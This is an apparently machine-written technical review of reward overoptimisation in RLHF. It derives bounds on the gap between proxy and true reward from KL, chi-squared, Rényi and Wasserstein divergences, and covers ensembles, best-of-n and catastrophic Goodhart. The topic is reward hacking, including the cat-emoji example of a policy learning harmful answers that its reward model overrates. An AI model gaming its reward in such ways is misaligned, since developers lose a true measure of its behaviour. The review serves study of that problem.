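# Reward overoptimisation in RLHF: how errors in a reward model ensemble limit the true reward a policy attains

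## Learned rewards, the true reward and reward model ensembles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good, as with the readability of a summary or the tone of a reply. They ask people to compare answers, fit a second model to predict those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the core of one of the three parts of modern post-training. The other two are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

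The second model, called the reward model, is the weak point. Its score is a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward learned from a finite and noisy set of comparisons. The true reward is what the designers want responses to score well on. Training raises the proxy reward, whether by producing better responses or by producing ones that the reward model overrates. The two rewards usually rise together at first, but later the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how this effect changes with the distance between the trained model and its starting point, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still starts from that work.

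A common remedy for overoptimisation is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. This can cancel errors that differ between models, but errors that all the models make remain. The true reward a policy can attain therefore depends on how much of the error the models share and on how far training has moved the policy from its starting point.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

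The standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers so that it responds to instructions. The resulting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives each possible action a probability, and here the actions are responses y to a prompt x. Next, the developers sample pairs of responses, ask annotators to choose the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable.

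Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that comparisons are easier to collect at scale because people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book), give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not the reason for it, which might have been the correct name, the extra detail or the cautious tone. A reward model fitted to many such labels may learn to reward all three. The labels are also noisy.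 Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

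P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means an 88 per cent chance. To build r, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the labelled pairs.

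Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding any amount C(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two versions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt also lead to the same optimal policy. The zero point on each prompt is therefore arbitrary, and developers fix it by convention, for instance by shifting the scores so that they average zero.

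### The gap between the proxy and the true reward

The reward error on a response is e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r*(x, y), where r is the reward model's score and r* is the true reward. This error is hard to interpret by itself because the scores on each prompt include an arbitrary constant. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt raises the average error there by 5, but it doesn't change how the reward model ranks the responses or which policy training on it would produce.

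Comparing with the reference policy on the same prompts removes the problem. Write E_π for the average over prompts and over responses from the optimised policy π, and E_ref for the same average under the reference policy. Since r* = r − e for every response, taking both averages and subtracting gives

E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*] = (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) − (E_π[e] − E_ref[e])

The true gain equals the proxy gain minus the proxy-true gap, which is the mean error under the optimised policy minus the mean error under the reference policy. Any C(x) appears in both means, so it cancels. The identity is exact and holds regardless of how the developers trained the reward model or optimised the policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) also measures every gain from the base model, and calls the reward error the "preference residual".

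Developers can observe the proxy gain during training but not the gap. If they know an upper limit on the gap, they can subtract it from the proxy gain to get a guaranteed minimum for the true gain. The identity also shows that the harm from an error depends on how training changes its frequency. A reward model that overrates every answer to medical questions by the same large amount does no harm, because the error is equally common before and after training. But an error that affects one response in a hundred before training can do great harm if training makes that response the usual one. Overoptimisation begins when further training increases the gap more than the proxy gain.

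### Optimisation with a KL penalty

Most developers hold the policy near its starting point with a penalty on the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the optimised policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. The average runs over responses from the optimised policy, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The training objective is then to find the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

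where the weight λ sets the price of moving away. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026. In practice developers lower the reward of each sampled response by λ times its log probability ratio and pass the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps.

The objective has a known exact solution:

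π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. A constant C(x) scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it doesn't affect the policy. Lowering λ gradually traces out the highest proxy reward any policy can reach at each level of KL divergence.

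### A three-response example

A prompt with three possible responses is enough to produce overoptimisation. Response A is useless, response B is good, and the reward model scores both correctly. Response C is rare and as useless as A, but the reward model scores it above B.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
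| B | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This reward model would look excellent on ordinary tests. If its developers drew pairs of responses from the reference policy, C would appear in about two of every hundred pairs, and the model would rank all the other pairs correctly.

Now apply the exact solution. At λ = 0.5 the factors exp(r/λ) are 1 for A, 7.39 for B and 54.6 for C. Multiplied by the reference probabilities they give 0.60, 2.88 and 0.55, which sum to 4.03, and division by that sum gives probabilities of 0.149, 0.715 and 0.136. The same calculation at other penalty weights fills in the rest:

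| λ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy-true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.611 | 0.043 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.715 | 0.136 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.412 | 0.577 | 2.31 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 4.59 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 1.98 |

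The proxy reward rises from 0.41 to almost 2. The true reward rises from 0.39 to 0.72, then falls back to about its starting value and finally almost to zero. Only C's proxy reward has an error, so the proxy reward's gain exceeds the true reward's gain by twice the probability of C, minus the initial difference of 0.02.

The true reward rises and then falls because, as λ decreases, B gains probability from A but loses it to C. The derivative of the true reward with respect to 1/λ is P(B) · (P(A) − P(C)), so the true reward rises as long as the policy gives A more often than C. The two probabilities are equal at λ ≈ 0.49, where each is 0.14, the true reward peaks at 0.716 and the KL divergence is about 0.61 nats. By λ ≈ 0.24 the true reward has lost its whole gain, and neither this point nor the peak can be identified from the proxy reward.

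### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and researchers usually convert n into a KL divergence with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The cost grows quickly on this scale. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to only about 8.4 nats.

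Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although much of the literature had treated it as an equality. It is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include duplicates, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts. It is inaccurate when a few responses have most of the probability. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

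They also give the exact probability that best-of-n returns each response. For the three responses above, it returns C if any of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It returns A only if every draw is A, which has probability 0.60ⁿ, and otherwise it returns B. The true reward peaks at 0.91 when n = 8 and falls to 0.37 by n = 100. At n = 8 the exact divergence is 0.86 nats, while the formula gives 1.20.

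That peak is well above the 0.716 of the KL-penalised policy because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A proxy reward of 2 for C lowers the true reward no more than 1.01 would, whereas the penalised solution weights C exponentially in its proxy reward, so the size of the overestimate matters. Sun and van der Schaar make the general point that the ranking matters more than the absolute scores for best-of-n. The advantage depends on the error, and best-of-n would also have failed early if C had been common under the reference policy. Real training runs also complicate the comparison because they do not reach the exact solution. On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO fell far below the highest proxy reward possible at a given divergence, while best-of-n came close to it.

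### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models for the same task, whose scores the developers combine into one. Its members have to differ, and some ways of making them differ take more compute than others. Coste and colleagues trained five members on identical data and changed only the random seed of the fine-tuning, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They could have given each member a different portion of the comparisons, but reward models trained on less data are individually worse. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, so that the models differed in their initial parameters and in the sample of text they had seen. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and model size, and compared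 ensembles that vary the pretraining seed with ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning seed.

Three rules for combining the scores are common:

- The mean of the members' scores.
- The minimum, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimisation. It prevents overestimation on a response as long as at least one member does not overestimate it.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance between members, which lowers the score of responses on which the members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead.

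The free constant of the Bradley-Terry model causes a problem when an ensemble takes the minimum of its members' scores. If one member's scores on a prompt are all 5 points lower than the other members' scores, the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble effectively acts as a single model. The mean avoids this problem because the members' constants average into one constant for the prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all members towards a common zero.

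What an ensemble can achieve depends on how the members' errors relate to each other. For member j, write the reward error as

e_j(x, y) = s(x, y) + u_j(x, y)

where s is the shared error, the same for all members, and u_j is the individual error, which varies between members and shrinks when they are averaged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this split and set apart a further piece, a constant offset per prompt, which cannot change which response wins. A shared error that varies from response to response can, and the members' disagreement gives no sign of it.

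The running example illustrates the difference with five members that all score A at 0 and B at 1. Only their scores for C vary, and its true reward is 0. The variance rule in the last column uses a weight of 0.5, as Coste and colleagues did in their main best-of-n experiments.

| Members' scores for C | Kind of error | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | individual only | 0 | −2 | −1 |
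| 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | mostly shared | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | shared only | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the members' errors are purely individual, the mean recovers the true reward exactly, though the errors of five real members would be unlikely to cancel exactly. All three rules then rank C below B, and optimisation leads to the good answer. In the middle row, the mean and the variance rule still rank C above B, while the minimum ranks them equally. When all members give the same wrong score, every rule returns 2, and the policy fails in the same way as it did with one reward model.

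Eisenstein and colleagues report one real case in which a single member gave a high score to an off-topic reply and the ensemble corrected it, and another in which every member approved of a wordy reply that did not answer the question. More varied members can still share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward was the average judgement of four language models, each from a different developer, including the model being trained. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems improved at first and then declined, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

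## Bounds from the divergence between the policy and its starting point

Developers can measure a reward model's error only on responses whose quality they can judge independently, and most of those come from the reference policy or models close to it. The optimised policy writes different responses, so bounding the gap between its proxy reward and its true reward requires inferring the error on its responses from the error measured on the others.

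The tool for this is the probability ratio w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The average of any quantity under π equals the average of w times that quantity under the reference policy, provided that π never produces a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. The gap then becomes

gap = E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(w − 1) · e]

On each prompt, w − 1 averages to zero, so the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores again cancels. The gap is the covariance, under the reference policy, between the error and the probability ratio w. It is large when training has raised the probability of responses that the reward model overrates.

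Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a covariance identity of this kind for the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, where w = exp(r/λ)/Z. They use it to predict the proxy gain from samples of the untrained model. Fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though small values of λ needed more. Predicting the gap in the same way would require the true reward.

### Four bounds on the gap

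Each of the following bounds replaces the covariance with one number that describes the error and another that describes the change in the policy.

Suppose first that the error always lies in an interval of width M. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, or the share of probability that training has moved from some responses to others. Moving a share of probability can change the mean error by at most M times that share, so

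gap ≤ M · TV

Training code usually tracks KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2), so the bound becomes M · √(KL/2). Wahi (2026) gives this version in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and notes that M is at most 2 if both rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Many reward models have no maximum score, which can leave M infinite. A weaker assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, meaning that for every number t

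log E_ref[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ s²t²/2

where ē is the mean error under the reference policy. A normal distribution satisfies this with equality when s is its standard deviation. To get from here to the gap, recall that the KL-penalised objective has a known maximum. With λ = 1 and any function f in place of the reward, E_π[f] − KL never exceeds log E_ref[exp f]. Setting f = t(e − ē) gives t · gap ≤ KL + s²t²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2 KL)/s, leaves

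gap ≤ √(2 s² KL)

An error in an interval of width M is always sub-Gaussian with s = M/2, which brings back the Pinsker version.

The third bound comes from the fact that a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

gap ≤ √(Var_ref(e) · χ²), where χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The error only has to have finite variance, but the policy must not raise any probability so much that χ² becomes very large.

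Finally, suppose that no response has become more than B times as probable as it was. Then

gap ≤ B · E_ref[max(e − ē, 0)]

The expectation is the average amount by which the error exceeds its mean, counting responses with below-average error as zero. It is finite whenever the average error is finite. Best-of-n sampling always satisfies such a cap with B = n, because a response can be selected only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability of producing it in a single draw.

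*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective when developers optimise a substitute for the true reward. The shortfall is at most the product of 1/(2λ), the variance of the difference between the two rewards, and the largest probability ratio on the path between the two optimal policies. Both the variance and the ratio are defined relative to the distribution used for measurement, so developers can tighten the bound by measuring on outputs that the optimised policies are likely to produce.

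The Rényi divergence, used in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), puts the divergences in these bounds in order. It has a parameter α and never decreases as α rises. It equals KL in the limit α = 1, log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. A limit on the largest ratio therefore also limits KL and χ², but a limit on KL doesn't limit χ² or the ratio. A bound that assumes less about the error needs more information about the policy. All four divergences ignore how similar the responses are, which Wasserstein bounds take into account.

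### The bounds on the three-response example

In the example with responses A, B and C, the reward model overrates only C, by 2 points, and the reference policy produces C once in a hundred responses. The error has range 2, mean 0.02 and variance 0.0396. For an error that takes two values M apart, the higher with probability p, the smallest valid sub-Gaussian parameter satisfies

s² = M² (1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p))

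which gives s² = 0.427 here.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Actual gap | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| Range × total variation | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Range × √(KL/2) (Pinsker) | 0.54 | 1.08 | 2.15 |
| √(2 s² KL), correct s | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| √(variance × χ²) | 0.12 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| Cap on the probability ratio | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| √(2 × variance × KL), invalid | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

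At λ = 0.25, the KL divergence is 2.31 nats, the χ² divergence is 32.7 and the largest probability ratio is 57.7. The Pinsker bound of 2.15 on the gap is useless because an error with range 2 can never produce a gap above 2.

A developer might mistakenly use the variance of the error as s² in the sub-Gaussian formula, as the last row does. The result is already too low at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 0.25 it is 0.43, less than half the actual gap. Variance can replace s² for a normal distribution, but this error is a rare spike, for which s² is nearly eleven times the variance. The ratio grows as the spike gets rarer. If C appeared once in a million responses, the variance would be 0.000004 while s² would still be 0.145.

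A bound guarantees improvement only if it is smaller than the proxy gain. At λ = 0.5 the chi-squared bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.28, and the actual gain is 0.33. The bound is this close because the probability ratio is highest where the error is, so the covariance comes closest to its maximum. The total variation and KL bounds do not guarantee any gain at this λ. Using the chi-squared bound requires knowing the variance. A developer who checked 100 responses from the reference policy would miss C with probability 0.37, measure a variance of zero and conclude that the gap was zero at any divergence.

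These are all upper bounds, so a larger divergence need not mean a larger gap. Wahi gives a counterexample with three responses that are equally likely under the starting policy and all have a true reward of 0. The proxy overrates one of them by 1 and scores the other two correctly. A policy that gives one of the correctly scored responses probability 0.7 and each of the others 0.15 is 0.280 nats from the starting policy and has a gap of −0.18. A policy that raises the probability of the overrated response to 0.4 is 0.013 nats away and has a gap of +0.07.

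### KL limits on the reward gain

The sub-Gaussian argument works for any score, including the proxy reward itself. Researchers had observed that the reward gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explained the pattern as an upper limit:

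E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2 σ² KL)

where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the reward under the reference policy. No training algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the reference policy's own distribution of scores. If that distribution has a somewhat heavier upper tail, of the type that statisticians call sub-gamma, the limit rises by a further term c · KL, where c measures the extra weight of the tail.

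For best-of-n, Mroueh substitutes log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence, and proves that this formula is an upper bound under weaker conditions than Beirami and colleagues had used. The reward no longer has to give every response a different score, and the set of responses can be infinite. The same proof also bounds other divergences, including χ² ≤ (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). At n = 100 that is 49, compared with 3.6 nats of KL. With this value, the chi-squared bound limits the gap in the three-response example to 1.40, using only n and the variance of the error. The actual gap is 1.25.

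Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that Mroueh's result is only an upper bound, that nobody can compute it without the optimised policy, and that it requires sub-Gaussian rewards. For the exact KL-penalised solution they derive an equality instead:

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = λ · (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π))

When the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, the two divergences are equal and the square-root formula holds exactly. In the three-response example at λ = 0.25, both divergences are about 2.31 nats, and λ times their sum gives the proxy gain of 1.15. Mroueh's limit, computed with the smallest valid σ² of 0.288, matches this gain to two decimal places.

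The true gain at that point is 0.02. A limit on how far the proxy reward can rise is a poor guide to the true reward, so Mroueh also subtracts a correction for overestimation from the proxy gain. The correction is

λ · log E[exp((e − ē)/λ)]

with the average taken over the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. It is 0.19 in the example, which lowers the upper limit on the true gain from 1.15 to 0.96. For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that the error never exceeds ε in either direction and obtains a limit on the true gain equal to the square-root term plus 2ε times a bound on total variation. These results are consistent with overoptimisation, but they limit the true gain only from above and guarantee no minimum.

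### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound fails completely if the error has no finite sub-Gaussian parameter and its upper tail is heavy enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any number M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

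The construction raises the total probability of the rare responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and scales down the probability of all other responses in proportion. The raised responses each score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the mean score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P_ref(score > t)), where P_ref is the probability under that policy. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, while the gain in mean score stays at least about c.

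Numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that an error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for t above 1, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in mean error | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | about 15 | 0.15 | about 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | about 15 | 0.0003 | about 10⁸ |

The second policy gives an ordinary answer 99,999 times in 100,000, so it is almost indistinguishable from the reference policy, yet its average proxy reward is 15 points higher. If the true reward has light tails, a KL divergence near zero keeps its mean near the starting value. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while the true reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies to language models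 because the reward depends only on the finished text, and any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some policy for choosing the next token.

Light tails prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues show that the mean of a light-tailed quantity stays finite at any finite KL divergence and returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. To guarantee that the true reward improves, they also assume that the error is independent of the true reward. The exponential factor in the optimal policy then splits into exp(r*/λ) · exp(e/λ), and the policy selects for true reward as strongly as it would without error. If the true reward has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as λ falls.

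Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption, and a reward model can violate it while being correct on average at every level of true reward. In one counterexample, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and raising the proxy score required to keep a response eventually brings the mean true reward back to 0. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis of tails to errors that depend on the true reward.

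Stronger limits on the policy also avoid this problem. In the table above, χ² grows a thousandfold while KL vanishes, so any fixed limit on χ² eventually rules the construction out. The error there has variance 0.75, so the χ² bound applies unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for Rényi divergences of every order above 1. It covers tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), with θ between 0 and 1, as well as lighter ones. Their bound has an additive constant that remains even when the policy has not moved, so it rules out unlimited inflation but is loose for small policy changes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a χ² penalty in training.

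Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one model based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found was very improbable under the starting policy. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

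This makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It does not explain ordinary overoptimisation, which also occurs with light-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between the error and the true reward causes it. The three-response example fits this suggestion because its error is bounded and the overrated response is a bad one.

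### Low error on the training distribution

A second negative result concerns when a reward model with a small average error on the training data guarantees a good policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) measure a policy by its regret, which is the true reward it loses relative to the best policy, scaled by the range of possible outcomes. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error limit and regret limit, if every reward model that meets the error limit leads to a policy that meets the regret limit. Otherwise, the distribution is unsafe.

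If the data distribution gives every possible response some probability, a small enough limit on the reward model's mean error always makes that distribution safe, but the required limit shrinks with the smallest probability. In the three-response example, the mean absolute error under the reference policy is 0.02, and a policy optimised without a penalty always answers C and earns no true reward. The mean error would have to be below 0.01 to guarantee that the reward model does not rank C above B. If C appeared once in a million responses, the limit would be one millionth.

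Any fixed limit on average error, however, can still allow a bad policy that relies on responses that are very rare in the training data. A reward model can hugely overrate those responses and still have a small average error if it is right about everything else. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, one of which replaces every space with a cat emoji. Answers in that style hardly ever appear in the training data, so a reward model can score them highly with almost no increase in training error, and the policy can learn to write them. If there are enough bad policies whose responses do not overlap, no data distribution is safe, because none can give substantial probability to all of them.

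A KL penalty with fixed weight does not prevent the failure. If the reference policy again gives C a probability of one in a million, a mean error of 0.001 allows the reward model to overrate C by 1,000 points. Even with a heavy penalty of λ = 10, the optimal policy multiplies C's probability by a factor proportional to e¹⁰⁰ and answers C almost always. The divergence is only about 14 nats, so the penalty is 140 points, while the proxy reward rises by nearly 1,000. Fluri and colleagues prove a version for RLHF, where the reward model learns from pairs of responses and the error limit applies to its predicted choice probabilities. Their result requires every prompt to have at least one bad response with sufficiently low probability under the reference policy. They expect language models to meet this condition because the models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

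These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with low training error exists, but not how often training produces one. Neural networks may generalise well or badly to unusual responses, and neither the training error nor the theorem shows which. The paper therefore presents its results as weak evidence about existing methods and as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

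Limiting how far the policy can move, whatever the reward model's scores are, restores a guarantee. If no response becomes more than B times as probable as it was under the reference policy, a mean absolute error of ε under the reference policy allows a gap of at most B · ε between the expected proxy and true rewards. A KL penalty caps this probability ratio only if the proxy reward has a limited range. With scores in an interval of width R and a penalty coefficient λ, the ratio is at most exp(R/λ), so halving λ squares the cap.

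Monteiro Paes and colleagues find the same exponential dependence when they compare the optimal policy for the proxy with the optimal policy for the true reward. The loss depends on the factor exp(e/λ), and they bound the loss by a constant times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. In the three-response example at λ = 0.25, their worst-case constant gives a bound of about 3.5 million, while the actual loss is 0.56. Such a bound shows that a sufficiently accurate proxy is safe, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular proxy is accurate enough.

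### A generalisation bound with reward shift

Developers also have to estimate the objective from a finite sample, and they often modify the KL term to keep training stable. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, account for the errors from both, along with the reward error, in one bound. They compare the score that developers compute during evaluation with the policy's true objective, which is its true reward minus λ times the exact KL divergence. They split the difference into three parts.

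The first part is sampling error. Developers evaluate n prompts with K responses each. To prevent rare responses from dominating the average, they clip each log probability ratio to the interval from −τ to τ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1 + 2λτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)))

The second part is the reward shift error, which comes from using the reward model on responses unlike its training data. It is at most

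√(1 + χ²) · √L

where L is the mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution and χ² measures how far the optimised policy's prompts and responses have moved from that distribution. This is the chi-squared bound again, with the mean squared error in place of the variance because Tang and colleagues do not subtract the error under the reference policy. In the three-response example at λ = 0.25 it gives 1.16, and the actual mean error under the optimised policy is 1.15.

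The third part is the error from clipping, which is at most λ times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratios. With τ = 3, it is 0.15 in the same example, because C has a log ratio of 4.05 and makes up more than half of the responses.

Of the three parts of the decomposition, only the sampling error shrinks as the number of evaluated prompts, n, grows. The other two stay the same. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on its training data and the policy has χ² = 24, the reward shift term is 0.5, half the reward scale. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of training prompts. Its analysis has no counterpart to the reward shift term because it assumes a linear reward function and direct access to the true reward.

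Tang and colleagues also separate the shift in prompts from the shift in responses. The factor √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of one factor for each. If medical questions make up 10 per cent of the labelled prompts and 50 per cent of those in use, the prompt factor is 1.67, even if the policy has not changed. New preference labels on medical questions would reduce that factor, but a stronger penalty on the policy would not.

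The bound implies that the best threshold for clipping the log ratios depends on the size of the evaluation. A low threshold reduces sampling noise but distorts the objective. The best compromise clips a fraction of the log ratios equal to twice the bracketed sum in the sampling formula. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each and 95 per cent confidence, this clips the most extreme 4.4 per cent. Choosing the best of M checkpoints on the same evaluation data increases the sampling error by a term that grows with log M.

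L is the hardest quantity to obtain. It compares the learned reward with the true reward, and Tang and colleagues note that pairwise preference labels do not typically reveal it. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons measures how well it predicts choices, not how far its scores are from the true rewards.

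## Bounds from Lipschitz assumptions

The divergence bounds ignore how similar responses are to each other. If the policy starts 1 per cent of its replies with "Certainly" and training makes it start all of them that way, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The divergence is about the same in the three-response example when the policy gives the useless answer C almost every time. A Lipschitz assumption takes similarity into account. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input.

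Researchers apply the Lipschitz assumption to two functions. The first maps a response to its reward, so the assumption means that similar responses have similar rewards. This often fails for text. The second maps a reward model to the true reward of the policy optimised against it, so the assumption means that a small error in the reward model lowers the true reward only slightly. This holds for any KL-penalised policy if the true reward is bounded, but the Lipschitz constant may be too large to give a useful bound.

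### From labelled responses to their neighbours

Let d(y, y′) be a distance between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose that the proxy reward r has Lipschitz constant L_r and the true reward r* has constant L*. A step from y to y′ changes r by at most L_r · d and r* by at most L* · d. In the worst case the two move in opposite directions, so for the error e = r − r*

|e(x, y′)| ≤ |e(x, y)| + (L_r + L*) · d(y, y′)

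The three-response example reaches this limit when A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so both Lipschitz constants are 1. The reward model scores B correctly and C is one unit from B, so the bound on the error at C is 2, which equals the actual error.

The same argument works for whole policies. Draw a response y from the optimised policy π and a response y′ from the reference policy, pairing them in any way that leaves each policy's own probabilities unchanged. The proxy-true gap is the average of e(y) − e(y′), which is at most L_r + L* times the average distance within the pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the best bound, and that smallest average is the Wasserstein distance W₁:

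gap ≤ (L_r + L*) · W₁(π, π_ref)

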